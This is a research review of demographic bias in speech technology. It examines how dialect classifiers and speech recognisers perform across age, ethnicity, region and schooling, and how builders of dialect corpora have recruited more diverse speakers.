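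That team combined an audio model with transcript models, giving the transcripts about 30% of the weight. Three of the top five systems used both sound and text, which fits Kuparinen's finding for Finnish that transcripts keep useful information when voices change. The organisers concluded that the task may have been too hard and that they should perhaps tell future teams which dialects to expect. Real users would often know this (a health line, for example, knows which province it serves), so 56% may be somewhat pessimistic for such uses.

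#### What Voxlect measures

Large benchmarks can hide these problems because they usually test on the collections they train on. For Voxlect, Feng and colleagues combined 30 corpora, with more than two million training clips in total. Their Arabic classifier was right 94% of the time when choosing among five varieties, but the test clips came from the same 30 corpora. They also tested the classifiers on short clips and clips with added noise, but they say they have not yet tested them across domains, for example by training on read speech and testing on natural speech.

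In some classifiers, all the clips for a class come from a single corpus. For the languages of India, the clips of Indian English came from Mozilla's Common Voice, and those of the other 22 languages came from IndicVoices. The classifier recognised Indian English 100% of the time, but the other languages only 64% to 87% of the time. Tamil and Santali sound very different from Hindi, as English does, yet they reached only 78% and 79%, so the classifier may have been partly recognising the corpus.

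Feng and colleagues report accuracy by language, and for some languages by dialect, but not by the speakers' age or schooling. Their averages, though based on two million clips, therefore don't show whether the classifiers work equally well for a retired farmer and a student.

### Training on older speakers and testing on younger ones

No published study seems to have made this comparison with a speech-based dialect classifier, or a similar one between people with little schooling and people with a lot, though several come close. This is the main gap in the evidence on skewed dialect corpora.

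In *Dialect levelling in Finnish*, Behravan, Hautamäki and colleagues (2014) used recordings made between 2007 and 2013 in Satakunta, a region in south-western Finland. They treated levelling as a nuisance that makes dialects harder to tell apart, and compared ordinary acoustic features with articulatory features, which describe how and where in the mouth a speaker forms each sound. The articulatory features gave higher accuracy and were less sensitive to age-related levelling. This suggests that the loss of accuracy across generations depends on the features a classifier uses, and that researchers can reduce it. The study doesn't show how large the loss would be for a classifier trained only on old speakers.

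In *An exploratory study on dialect density estimation*, Johnson, Shankar and colleagues (2024) studied African American English in 65 people from five American cities, aged from their early teens to over 90, and in 203 children aged 9 to 13 from the Atlanta area. They predicted five levels of dialect density, the number of documented dialect features in a recording divided by the number of words, rather than assigning people to dialects. The method worked for both groups, but they trained and tested it on each group separately. The study therefore doesn't show whether a classifier trained on one age group works on another.

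They also cite earlier work in which adding information about grammar and rhythm made dialect classifiers trained on adults more robust for children. This is closer to a cross-age test, but children's voices differ from adults' for physical reasons, so the result is a poor guide to how well a classifier carries over between 75-year-olds and 25-year-olds.

Johnson and colleagues left out two sets of interviews, from Detroit and Washington, because fieldworkers had recorded them decades earlier on different devices. In preliminary experiments, these recordings were easy to tell apart by device as well as by dialect. Any comparison of generations is likely to have the same problem. If researchers train a classifier on old tapes of old people and test it on new recordings of young ones, a fall in accuracy could come from the recording device, the generation or both.

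Dunn and Wong (2022), in *Stability of Syntactic Dialect Classification Over Space and Time*, tested classifiers for 12 dialects of English every month for three years, using texts from 1,120 cities. They used how fast accuracy fell to find regions where grammar was changing. Their method would suit a comparison of generations, but they applied it to writing, and three years is much shorter than the gap between a grandparent and a grandchild. The University of York reports that the linguist George Bailey tracks dialect levelling over time with models that predict where in northern England a person comes from.

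In *Exploring Diachronic and Diatopic Changes in Dialect Continua*, Jeszenszky and colleagues predicted people's answers to dialect surveys less accurately for regions associated with several age groups than for regions where one group stood out. A classifier tested on a mixed population may face the same difficulty, but this evidence is indirect because survey answers don't capture differences in voices or microphones.

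The data for a proper test may already exist in Finland. Törö, Suni and Šimko (2024), in *Emergent Dialectal Patterns*, used recordings that Finns had donated online in recent years. The full collection has more than 20,000 speakers and lists their age groups. They used 5,457 of these speakers, the same number from each of 17 regions. A classifier that had to choose among all 17 regions never predicted some of them, so they trained separate classifiers to tell each pair of regions apart. The pairs hardest to separate tended to be neighbours, and the regions fell into north-eastern and south-western groups, much as linguists divide Finnish dialects.

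The researchers balanced men and women but not age, income or education. They warn that some of the regional pattern may reflect differences in who lives where, and that people in richer areas may own better recording equipment. Someone could still train a classifier on this collection's older donors and test it on other older donors and younger ones from the same regions. Microphone differences would be less of a problem than with archive tapes because the recordings come from one project and similar situations. But the older donors chose to record themselves online, and their dialect may already be closer to the standard than that of the villagers interviewed in the 1960s.

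Another possible source is the Language Bank of Finland's *Follow-up Study of Dialects of Finnish, downloadable version*. Since 1989, linguists have returned to ten rural municipalities every ten years to record how the dialects develop. If each round includes old and young residents, researchers could train a classifier on the old speakers from one round and test it on the young ones, who were recorded at about the same time. They could also test it on speakers from later rounds, though the recording equipment would probably have changed. The ten municipalities are spread over the main dialect groups, with only one or two in each, so a classifier might learn to recognise a municipality instead of a dialect.

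## Which groups of speakers does speech recognition serve worse?

Researchers have compared error rates between groups of speakers far more often for speech recognition than for dialect classification. These comparisons show the clearest disadvantages for Black Americans, children, and speakers of dialects far from the standard language. Results for older adults vary between sets of recordings. Hardly any of the comparisons include schooling, although little schooling is one of the traits that distinguish the speakers in many dialect corpora.

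### Black and white Americans

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognisers on interviews with Black and white Americans. All five had nearly twice the word error rate for Black speakers, according to the summary in *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language* (2023), by Lonergan, Qian and colleagues. The interviews came from two collections, one of African American Vernacular English and one recorded across California, so recording conditions may have differed too.

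Koenecke and colleagues matched Black and white speakers on age and on sex, but Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that they weren't matched on combinations of the two, such as older women. Black speakers from Rochester had error rates close to those of white speakers, so race alone doesn't explain the gap in error rates. The way people speak in a particular city probably matters too.

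Later audits found a similar gap. For *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024), Veliche, Huang and colleagues created the Fair-Speech data set by paying 593 people in the United States to record voice commands in their own words. The table gives word error rates for Whisper large-v2, the largest recogniser they tested.

| Group | Speakers | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 180 | 9.5% |
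| White | 124 | 4.0% |
| Men | 272 | 7.9% |
| Women | 321 | 3.9% |
| Aged 18–22 | 84 | 4.5% |
| Aged 23–30 | 95 | 4.6% |
| Aged 31–45 | 285 | 7.5% |
| Aged 46–65 | 129 | 3.7% |
| Income up to $50,000 | 335 | 5.4% |
| Income $50,000–100,000 | 217 | 6.4% |
| Income above $100,000 | 41 | 3.6% |

Herron and colleagues doubted some of these differences. Voices change little in middle age, so people aged 31 to 45 should not have twice the error rate of people aged 46 to 65. The men in the sample were also far more likely than the women to be Black, so ethnicity could explain part of the gap between the sexes.

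Herron and colleagues removed noisy recordings and extreme speakers, and averaged each person's errors before averaging over a group. They then compared only people who matched on every recorded trait except one. With three recognisers, the differences by age, sex and income disappeared, but the difference by ethnicity remained, with higher error rates for Black speakers whatever their age, sex or income.

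The size of the gap depends on the recogniser. Veliche and colleagues trained one on about 30,000 hours of transcribed video, and it had error rates of 14.2% for Black speakers and 6.3% for white speakers. They trained another on more than two million hours, most of it with automatic transcripts, and the rates were 4.9% and 4.0%. More data may have narrowed the gap, but the second recogniser was also almost six times as large, so it's unclear how much each change contributed.

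Some newer systems transcribe speech as phonemes instead of words. In *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026) tested two of them, ZIPA and WhisperIPA, on four speech collections that include details about the speakers. They used the phoneme error rate, which is calculated like the word error rate. In a collection of English accents from around the world, ZIPA's rate was about 7 points higher for Black speakers than for white speakers, though each ethnic group had only 6 to 23 people.

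Phoneme errors are harder to interpret than word errors because the reference pronunciation may not match what the speaker said. Saha and colleagues produced their references by automatically converting written transcripts to phonemes, which usually gives a standard pronunciation. If a Londoner says "bruvver" for "brother" and the system correctly outputs a *v*, the reference has a *th* and the *v* counts as an error. They therefore also calculated a more lenient error rate that allows swaps between similar sounds. This rate was lower, but the differences between groups mostly remained.

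### Children and older adults

Audits consistently show that recognisers make more errors on children's speech. Findings on older adults are mixed, and several of the best-known are about older systems.

*Spraakherkenning, wa is da?* (Herygers, 2022), a master's thesis on Flemish, reviews studies that found higher error rates for older speakers. In a 2008 study of recordings from the US Supreme Court, speakers aged 59 to 87 had an error rate 31% higher, in relative terms, than speakers under 55. In a 2012 study of European Portuguese, people aged 81 to 86 had a rate 41% higher than people aged 60 to 65. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) cites research that found the lowest error rates at ages 28 to 36 and the highest at 60 to 81.

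*A Deep Dive into the Disparity of Word Error Rates* (2023) compared Indian lecturers by when they began teaching, which is a rough guide to age. Whisper did worst on those who started before 1980 and best on those who started after 2001. The lecturers were all highly educated, so a lack of schooling can't explain why Whisper made more errors on the older ones.

Other recent results show little or no disadvantage. Saha and colleagues compared age groups in three of their four collections:

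- In interviews with African Americans, speakers under 20 had clearly higher phoneme error rates than adults. Those over 50 did not differ significantly from those in their twenties.
- In the Sonos data, a large set of voice commands in American English, people aged 42 to 54 had slightly lower rates than people aged 17 to 28.
- In the collection of English accents, WhisperIPA did worst on people aged 45 to 59, but there were only five of them and the difference was not significant.

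Studies probably disagree partly because they define "old" differently. Veliche and colleagues left out people over 65 because they had too few, so the oldest group in Fair-Speech is mostly of working age. A group labelled "over 50" can contain mainly people in their fifties, whose voices have changed much less than those of people in their eighties.

Health may also explain why speech recognition serves older speakers worse. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. The word error rate was about 14 points higher for people with dementia than for people with normal cognition, but no higher for people with mild impairment. Age made no significant difference once diagnosis was taken into account.

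In a second analysis, Cohn and colleagues replaced diagnosis with measurements of the voice, such as loudness and pauses. In this analysis, the error rate rose by about half a point for each year of age. The people with dementia were on average seven years older than those with normal cognition, so this apparent effect of age may have been an effect of dementia. An audit that records age but not health could also mistake an effect of illness for one of age, and few dialect corpora record health.

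### Regional dialects

Recognisers generally do worse on dialects that are further from the speech they were trained on, but region matters much less in some languages than in others. For American English, Saha and colleagues found that six regional groups in the Sonos data had almost the same error rates. The groups with significantly higher error rates were non-native speakers from Asia and Latin America.

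Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) used the same data to see where errors arise inside a recogniser, in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*. They trained small classifiers to identify phonemes from the embeddings of six speech models and compared F1 scores across groups. The relative gap between the best and worst groups was 4.5% to 7.7% for what they call dialect, 2.7% to 4.2% for age and under 1% for sex. Their three dialect groups were native speakers, Latino speakers and Asian speakers, so the dialect gap mostly measures foreign accents. The age gap compares children with adults under 55.

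Dutch recognisers show larger regional differences. *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) examined a Dutch recogniser by region, age, sex and whether speakers were native. According to Herygers, error rates on speech read aloud varied less between regions for children and teenagers than for adults over 60, as would be expected if younger people's speech had moved closer to standard Dutch.

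Herygers tested a recogniser trained on Dutch from the Netherlands on recordings from Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. It did worse on speakers from West Flanders and Limburg, whose dialects other Flemish people also find hard to understand. It also did worse on children, male speakers and non-native speakers.

#### Spanish captions

Jimenez and Kern (2026), in *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, used YouTube to caption speech from 278 people from seven Latin American countries or territories. The word error rate ranged from 16% for Puerto Ricans to 24% for Argentines, but the Puerto Rican figure comes from only five speakers, all women. The rate was 20% for women and 21% for men.

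These gaps may come more from the recordings than from the dialects. The Mexican recordings were TEDx talks, while the others were mostly scripted sentences. The Puerto Ricans and Venezuelans made theirs in New York, San Francisco or London. When Jimenez and Kern included loudness in their statistical model, none of the differences between countries remained significant. Loudness may vary between regions, but it also depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker.

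Rankings of dialects by error rate can differ between studies of the same service. Herygers describes two 2017 studies of YouTube's English captions. Californian English had the lowest error rate of five varieties in one study and the highest of four American varieties in the other.

#### Bengali dialects

The differences are much larger in Bengali. Dipto, Hossain and colleagues (*Are ASR foundation models generalized enough to capture features of regional dialects*, 2025) collected more than 78 hours of mostly spontaneous speech from 394 people in ten regions of Bangladesh. They tested several recognisers, including two they trained further on these recordings. The best got 70% of words wrong on average, with error rates of 36% for Tangail and 86% for Kishoreganj.

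The amount of training data doesn't explain the ranking. Sylhet had by far the most, 13.5 hours, but an error rate of 75%. Tangail had just under 5 hours. Across the ten regions, training hours and error rate have a correlation of about 0.26, so if anything, regions with more data had slightly higher error rates.

Distance from standard Bengali predicts the error rate better. In the test recordings, 23% of the distinct words from Tangail were missing from a standard Bengali vocabulary, compared with 47% for Kishoreganj and 63% for Chittagong. The share of missing words has a correlation of about 0.76 with the error rate, but this falls to about 0.45 without Tangail.

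Dipto and colleagues also checked by hand whether the recognisers transcribed dialect words correctly, using about 50 such words per region. Before further training, the best recogniser got between 1% and 9% of them right and often replaced dialect words with similar-sounding standard ones. After further training, it got 16% right for Kishoreganj and 53% for Sylhet.

### Equal hours, unequal errors

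One way to avoid such differences is to train a recogniser on the same amount of speech from every dialect. Lonergan and colleagues tried this for Irish, which has no spoken standard and three main dialects: Ulster, Connacht and Munster. They trained the same speech model on 12 combinations of recordings, each including five hours of non-native speech, and tested each version on new speakers reading new sentences. The test set was balanced by dialect and sex.

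| Hours of training speech (Ulster / Connacht / Munster) | Ulster error | Connacht error | Munster error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 / 16 / 16 | 37.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| 46 / 16 / 16 | 31.0% | 28.6% | 25.8% |
| 46 / 46 / 46 | 26.3% | 23.7% | 20.0% |
| 0 / 46 / 46 | 46.1% | 28.0% | 22.8% |

With equal hours of training speech from each dialect, Ulster speakers had the highest error rate, whether the total was small or large. They still had the highest error rate when the training data included nearly three times as much Ulster speech as speech from either other dialect. The Ulster recordings did help, since removing them raised the error rate for Ulster speakers by 20 points.

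A likely reason is that dialects can benefit from each other's recordings. When Lonergan and colleagues removed all the Connacht speech from the largest set, Connacht's error rate rose by only 7 points, to 30.5%. Removing the Munster speech raised Munster's error rate by 16 points, to 35.8%. Connacht lies between Ulster and Munster, and its speakers did about as well with extra speech from either as with extra Connacht speech. Munster recordings therefore also helped Connacht speakers, while Ulster speakers had to rely mainly on their own 46 hours.

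The test set held only 2.5 hours of speech, so some of the gap could come from the particular people or sentences chosen for each dialect. The order stayed the same in all the balanced versions, but they all used the same test set, so this doesn't rule that out. However, Herygers describes a similar result for Swiss German. A recogniser whose training data included one interview in the Graubünden dialect and twelve in the Zurich dialect had an error rate of about 20% on Graubünden and 40% on Zurich.

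The phoneme study of the Sonos data suggests another reason why extra training may not equalise errors. A model could place one group's vowels consistently in the wrong part of its embedding, or it could scatter them more widely. A small program trained on that group can easily learn to correct a consistent shift, but scattered vowels are harder to correct because they overlap with their neighbours. Herron and colleagues found some evidence of both, but they conclude that scatter is probably the larger obstacle to equal accuracy. The same groups almost always did worst whichever group the small programs were trained on, and those groups' vowels and consonants were more widely scattered.

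### Schooling and social class

Only one of these audits, by Cohn and colleagues, tested schooling directly. It found no effect of education on word error rate among older adults. But 40 of the 83 speakers had a qualification beyond a college degree, and only two had stopped at high school, so the result is not evidence about people who left school at 12, as many speakers in dialect corpora did.

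Of the seven speech collections considered here, only the Alexa commands and the ICSI corpus record speakers' schooling, and neither seems suited to studying people who had little of it. Fair-Speech records income but not schooling. The Sonos data include sex, age, dialect and, for 98 speakers, ethnicity. *FairLENS* (2024), with more than 2,300 participants and 300 hours of speech, includes sex, age, race and accent. Veliche and colleagues list three other public collections, and only the ICSI corpus, a set of recorded meetings, includes education. It was recorded at a computer science institute, where few people are likely to have left school early.

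Income and social class are partial substitutes for schooling. In Fair-Speech, people earning above $100,000 had the lowest error rate, but the middle-income group had a higher error rate than the lowest-income group. When Herron and colleagues compared people who matched on other traits, income made no significant difference.

That comparison could easily have missed a real difference, because few speakers were wealthy. Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers, n, that each of two groups needs:

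n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error rate between speakers, and δ is the difference the researchers want to detect. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If σ is 15 points and δ is 10 points, each group needs about 35 people. The error rates of the poorest and richest groups in the table differ by less than 2 points. Detecting a 2-point difference with the same σ would require about 880 people per group, and the richest group had 41.

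*Classist Tools* (2024) used three recognisers to transcribe American television programmes and compared the results with published subtitles. Error rates were lower for programmes about people of higher social class and for programmes with white characters. But the subtitles don't identify the speaker, so each episode or film has a single error rate covering all its characters. Subtitles also often shorten what people say, and actors may exaggerate a working-class accent. The result is a reason to investigate social class, but it doesn't show how well recognisers work for working-class people in ordinary conversation.

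Speech recognisers might make more errors with people who have little schooling for two plausible reasons. Their speech may be further from the standard language, as dialectologists assume when they choose such informants, and the Bengali results suggest that this would increase errors. They may also have poorer equipment. Herron and colleagues note that low-income speakers in Fair-Speech were more likely to record in noisy conditions or on old devices. An audit would have to record schooling, dialect and sound quality to tell these explanations apart.

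A comparison of groups would need many speakers, since people in the same group can differ widely. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (Wormald and Harrington, 2026) examined 13 men who spoke non-standard varieties of British English. Error rates varied between the men, and no single feature of their speech accounted for the best and worst results.

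### What carries over to dialect classifiers

The methods used to study speech recognition carry over most directly to dialect classifiers. Researchers should average a classifier's accuracy by speaker before comparing groups, and they should compare older and younger people who are alike in other ways. The warning from Fair-Speech also applies, because an apparent effect of age may come from another trait that is more common in one age group.

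The age gap may be reversed in dialect classifiers. Jimenez and Kern suggest that speech recognisers do worse on older people because most of the training speech comes from younger adults. In many dialect corpora most speakers are old, so a classifier trained on them could do worse on young people.

This reversal may be incomplete because hoarse or irregular voices can be harder for any program to process, even one trained on many old speakers. Many dialect classifiers also use embeddings from a general speech model. If that model represents old voices less precisely, a classifier trained only on old speakers could still do worse on them than we would expect from its training data. None of these audits measures the size of either effect in dialect classifiers.

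A dialect that is hard to transcribe can still be easy to identify. In the Irish experiments, Ulster speech was the hardest to transcribe. Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards spoken dialect identification of Irish*, then trained dialect classifiers on 46 hours of speech from each dialect. Their best system that used only sound was right 73% of the time overall and 94% of the time on Ulster speech, but it often confused Connacht with Munster. Adding a classifier that used transcripts raised overall accuracy to 76%, mostly by improving results for Connacht and Munster.

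Ulster speech's distance from the other dialects probably explains both results. It makes Ulster speech harder to transcribe, because recordings of the other dialects help less, but easier to identify. In Bengali, Tangail speech is the closest to the standard and the easiest to transcribe, so a dialect classifier might struggle to tell it from standard Bengali, although Dipto and colleagues did not test this. A classifier might also struggle to identify the dialect of young people whose speech has levelled.

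A recogniser's mistakes can also cause mistakes in a classifier that works from transcripts. When a recogniser replaces dialect words with standard ones, as the Bengali one often did, it removes evidence of where the speaker comes from. Some of these replacements matter little to a reader who wants only the meaning.

Transcription errors can also be easier to notice than wrong dialect labels. A reader can often still understand a sentence with one wrong word in ten, and may notice that the word doesn't fit. A dialect label is either right or wrong, and the reader can't tell which from the label alone. Listeners can also usually agree on the words a person said, but they may not agree on the dialect of someone who grew up in Trabzon with parents from Ankara and now speaks near-standard Turkish.

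A classifier's accuracy can also vary more between people than a word error rate does. If the standard deviation is 20 points, as in the earlier example of a classifier that was 85% accurate, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 63 speakers per group, according to the formula. A corpus of 16 people is therefore too small to show whether a classifier works less well for young people or for people with little schooling, even if it includes some of each.

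## How have corpus builders recorded a broader range of speakers?

To test a dialect classifier on younger or better-educated people, researchers need recordings of them, and lists of village pensioners won't help find these speakers. Some corpus builders have paid speakers region by region. Others have recorded two generations from the same places, appealed to the public on television, or visited care homes. These methods reached people whom the older dialect surveys missed, but still left some groups out.

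### Equal hours from every region

The Swiss German corpus *STT4SG-350* was designed to include the same amount of speech from each of seven dialect regions, whatever its population. Zurich has about 1.6 million German speakers and Valais about 0.1 million, but the corpus has 49 hours from Zurich and 52 from Valais. In total, 316 people recorded 343 hours, with 43 to 47 speakers per region.

Participants used a web app that showed them Standard German sentences from newspapers and parliamentary minutes. They translated each sentence into their own dialect and said it aloud. They also gave their dialect region, age group, gender and the postcode of the place where they grew up or went to school, but not their level of schooling. The researchers capped the number of recordings per person. In an earlier Swiss German corpus of about 4,000 speakers, three people had supplied 23% of the recordings.

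The researchers recruited everyone in the test set and half of the people in the training set through a crowdsourcing platform, and the rest through newspaper advertisements, personal contacts, schools, universities and a job platform for seniors. People in their twenties are overrepresented, and those from their thirties to their sixties are well represented. Teenagers and people in their seventies are underrepresented, and nobody is 80 or over. The job platform reaches pensioners who still want to work, which may be why it didn't make up for the shortage of speakers in the oldest age groups.

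Participants earned 70 francs for half an hour of speech in the first phase and 110 francs for an hour and a half in the second. At these rates, payments to speakers would have totaled about 32,000 francs, or a little over 90 francs per hour of speech, excluding staff time. The researchers estimate that their method costs four to six times less than transcribing existing recordings, because the sentence on the screen already provides the text.

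Paying speakers did not solve every recruitment problem. The researchers raised the pay to 200 francs in the last three weeks to attract more people. In the first phase they could not find any men from Valais, so the test speakers for that region are all women. Some regions have as few as eight test speakers. If a classifier were right 85% of the time and the within-speaker correlation were 0.3, as in the earlier example, the margin of error for a region with eight test speakers would be about 14 percentage points.

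*VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger Indian project, which recorded 158,441 people from 165 districts. The project's rules called for at least 800 speakers per district, a balance of men and women, and ages spread evenly from 20 to 70. Each speaker could contribute at most 15 minutes of speech and had to show identity documents to prove that they lived in the postal area they named. Local coordinators travelled around each district to find speakers.

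Pulikodan and colleagues asked speakers to describe pictures in their own words, so people who could not read could take part, which the Swiss app did not allow. They recorded age and schooling, but list only gender and years of residence as released with each clip. Outside researchers therefore can't use the released fields to check whether ages were spread as evenly as planned, or to compare a classifier's accuracy between age groups.

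### Two generations from the same places

The organisers of a survey of Shanghai's dialects planned from the start to compare generations. Hu reports in *Shanghai dialect a true tongue twister* that the city's language committee was looking for 84 speakers, the older ones born between 1941 and 1950 and the younger ones between 1971 and 1980. All of them had to have grown up in the area whose variety they spoke, with parents from the same area, and to have at least a primary education.

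The schooling rule sets a minimum, the reverse of the rule in many older surveys. It would have excluded people who never went to school, most of whom were probably in the older group. Hu does not explain the rule, but the organisers may have needed speakers who could read a word list.

In Puxi, the part of Shanghai west of the river, more than 400 people applied and over half of them qualified. The organisers struggled to find suitable candidates in the suburbs, where the local varieties differ more from downtown speech. Qingpu district had seven applicants, of whom one qualified. The island of Chongming had 29 applicants and two ideal candidates, and Fengxian had dozens of applicants, none of them suitable.

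The organisers then extended the deadline by a month and loosened the rules. They no longer required a speaker's spouse to come from the same area, and they raised the limit on time spent living elsewhere from four years to six, partly because many young people leave for university. A local heritage expert whom they had first turned away now qualified. He had spent five years in the army in another province, and his wife came from a neighbouring district.

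Even under the looser rules, the younger speakers had hardly ever left the area and had local parents. They have probably kept more dialect than most people their age, so comparing the two groups would understate how far the generations differ. The younger speakers are also now in their mid-forties to mid-fifties, and Hu reports that many people born since the 1990s no longer speak the dialect at all.

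The Corpus of Regional African American Language has about 160 hours of interviews with 222 main speakers, in eight parts recorded in different places and periods. According to *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), its builders grouped speakers by gender and age in every part, but by social class in only three. They also defined the age groups separately for each part, so pooling the "oldest group" from several cities may combine people of quite different ages.

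### Asking the public to donate speech

In 2020, Finland's national broadcaster Yle ran comic advertisements on radio and television asking people to donate their speech. Donors opened a website or phone app, chose a theme such as pets, summer or the pandemic, looked at a video, picture or question, and talked. *Lahjoita puhetta* (Moisio, Porjazovski and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting collection of about 3,600 hours from more than 20,000 people. Törö, Suni and Šimko later looked for regional patterns in it.

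Between recordings, the app asked donors about their dialect background, age, gender, native language, birthplace, place of residence, occupation and education. Moisio and colleagues analyse only the first four, so their paper does not show how many donors had little schooling. Anyone with access to the education answers could count these donors, and could then compare how well dialect classifiers work for speakers with different amounts of schooling, a comparison that is currently missing.

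People from all regions and age groups took part, but unequally. Women donated more than three times as much speech as men, while children under 11 and people over 80 gave little. About half of the speech came from two of the eight dialect groups. Donors also needed enough Finnish to understand the privacy notice.

The imbalance between men and women may have made speech recognition less accurate for men. A recogniser trained on part of the collection got 32% of men's words wrong and 24% of women's. Moisio and colleagues attribute the gap to the small amount of male speech in the training data, but they did not test this by training on equal amounts of male and female speech.

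Donated recordings cost little per speaker, but this campaign depended on free access to a national audience. The number of recordings peaked when Yle advertised more. Moisio and colleagues also had to pay companies to transcribe about 1,600 hours.

Anonymous donation makes it less certain that a split is speaker-independent. The campaign did not ask for names, so Moisio and colleagues count each browser or installed app as one speaker. Someone who donated from both a phone and a laptop would count as two speakers, and their recordings could end up in both the training and test data.

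An appeal on social media reached speakers of Moroccan Tamazight much less evenly. In *TutlAit v1*, Chadi, Ait El Arbi and colleagues (2026) recruited volunteers through LinkedIn and Instagram, adapting their announcements to each of the three main regional communities. They also added clips from films, television series and other media. The corpus has about 21 hours of speech.

| Variety | Share of Morocco's population | Hours in the corpus |
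|---|---|---|
| Souss | 14.2% | 6.75 |
| Atlas | 7.4% | 14.08 |
| Rif | 3.2% | 0.05 |

If recording hours had been proportional to the census figures, Souss would have about 12 hours and Rif about 2.7. Instead, Rif has 22 clips totalling three minutes, which Chadi and colleagues acknowledge is too little to train or test a classifier. Souss has nearly twice as many speakers as Atlas but less than half as much speech, so community size was a poor guide to the number of volunteers.

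The recording task probably also favoured people with more schooling. Volunteers read a sentence in Modern Standard Arabic and said it in Tamazight, so people who could not read Arabic could not take part. Older villagers with little schooling, the typical speakers in traditional dialect surveys, would be unlikely to see the announcement on LinkedIn and might be unable to do the task.

### Recording the very old

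Some corpus builders have set out to record more old people, although many dialect recordings are already of pensioners. For *SeniorTalk*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded 202 people aged 75 to 85, from 16 provinces, talking freely in pairs at care facilities. They point out that two existing collections of elderly Mandarin speech accept speakers from the age of 55 and consist of reading aloud.

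Each person received 330 to 400 yuan, or roughly 1,200 to 1,450 yuan for each of the 55.5 hours of conversation. The speakers were 131 women and 69 men, although Chen and colleagues describe them as balanced by gender. They say women were easier to recruit, probably because women live longer. If the speakers lived in the facilities, they may have been in poorer health than others their age.

*WildElder* used online videos instead of recruiting speakers. Its builders searched video sites for phrases such as "80 years old" and "nursing home" and looked for channels run by older people. Less than half of the more than 71 hours of video they found was usable speech. Annotators could not check ages against documents, so they estimated them from titles, captions, and the speakers' appearance, voices, and statements about themselves.

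Both corpora show how much age groups within "the elderly" can differ. On *WildElder*, the best recogniser got about 13% of characters wrong for people aged 70 to 75 and 24% for those aged 90 to 95, though the oldest group had only 30 test sentences. This is a reason to report ages in narrow bands rather than as "over 60".

Neither corpus would be much use for training a dialect classifier. Chen and colleagues noted each speaker's province, which may contain several dialects, and rated the strength of the accent. Most of the speech in *WildElder* has a light or moderate accent. The recordings could still help to detect whether a classifier relies on speakers' age. If a classifier trained on old villagers assigned many of these older speakers with near-standard speech to the same regional dialect, it might be responding to the age of their voices rather than to their dialect.

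The accent ratings also show that a corpus that fills an age gap can still have a dialect gap. One recogniser that Chen and colleagues trained on their own data got 21% of characters wrong for speakers with no accent and 64% for speakers with a heavy accent.

### Weaker dialect and less certain labels

Broader recruitment brings in people whose dialect has levelled, whom strict selection rules exclude. Moisio and colleagues trained a classifier to sort the donated Finnish recordings into broad dialect groups. It classified 41% of test recordings correctly and never correctly identified several of the groups. The researchers suggest that donors used dialect less, and less strongly, than people in corpora built to record dialect.

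Transcripts did not help the Finnish classifier either. Trained on the same recordings, it was 40% accurate with sound alone and 33% accurate with sound and transcripts. In Kuparinen's tests on Finnish interviews from the 1960s, transcripts had nearly doubled accuracy on new speakers. The older speakers' stronger dialect may explain part of the difference, but the transcripts and classifiers also differed.

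The way researchers elicit speech can also make it less dialectal. The Swiss researchers warn that people who translate a Standard German sentence may stay closer to its wording than they would in conversation. Describing a picture or talking about their summer gives speakers no Standard German wording to follow.

Broader recruitment also makes it harder to say which dialect a person speaks. For *Ramsa* (2026), a corpus of Emirati Arabic, researchers interviewed 13 women and one man, mainly students at the University of Sharjah. Many reported using several subdialects. Oberkircher and colleagues recorded nine Saarland speakers, who gave their dialect five different names. For *Sagalee* (2025), a corpus of the Ethiopian language Oromo, speakers chose a dialect label based on their birthplace, because the public was not familiar with any classification of the dialects. Someone who moved away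 as a child could therefore be mislabeled.

Wrong labels in a test set usually lower the measured accuracy. If a classifier's true accuracy is a, a share e of the labels is wrong, and there are k dialects, then:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e / (k − 1)

The formula assumes that the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other dialects and are unrelated to the classifier's errors. With four dialects, a true accuracy of 80% and 10% of labels wrong, the measured accuracy is 0.72 + 0.0067, or about 73%. In practice, people are more likely to mislabel speech as a neighbouring dialect, and the classifier may confuse the same neighbours, so measured accuracy could fall by less.

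Researchers can check labels by listening. For *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), a set of English conversations in 14 accents, speakers named their own accent and the organisers checked it against sample recordings. The Swiss researchers listened to at least ten recordings from every participant, partly to confirm the dialect, and everyone passed. Such checks catch mistakes, but a strict listener may also reject genuine speakers whose dialect has levelled, and the corpus would then lose people the researchers had worked to recruit.

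A better solution is to keep separate records of where a person grew up and how strong their dialect is. The Swiss corpus has a postcode for most speakers, and *SeniorTalk* and *WildElder* have ratings of accent strength. With both kinds of record, researchers could report a classifier's accuracy on speakers from the same place with strong and faint dialects, without deciding in advance who counts as a real speaker.

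### What a dialect corpus should report

Datasheets and data statements describe data sets in a standard form. A datasheet records what a data set contains, how its builders collected it and what it is for. A data statement focuses on who the speakers are and the situation in which they spoke. Zaghouani writes that dialect researchers have adopted both unevenly.

He wrote his 12 guidelines for dialect resources because language models are used to help make such resources. He asks builders to keep human speech and writing as the main material, involve the community, have native speakers review anything a model helped to produce, and document every processing step. He also asks for a datasheet covering collection methods, coverage and limitations, but doesn't specify which facts about speakers it should contain.

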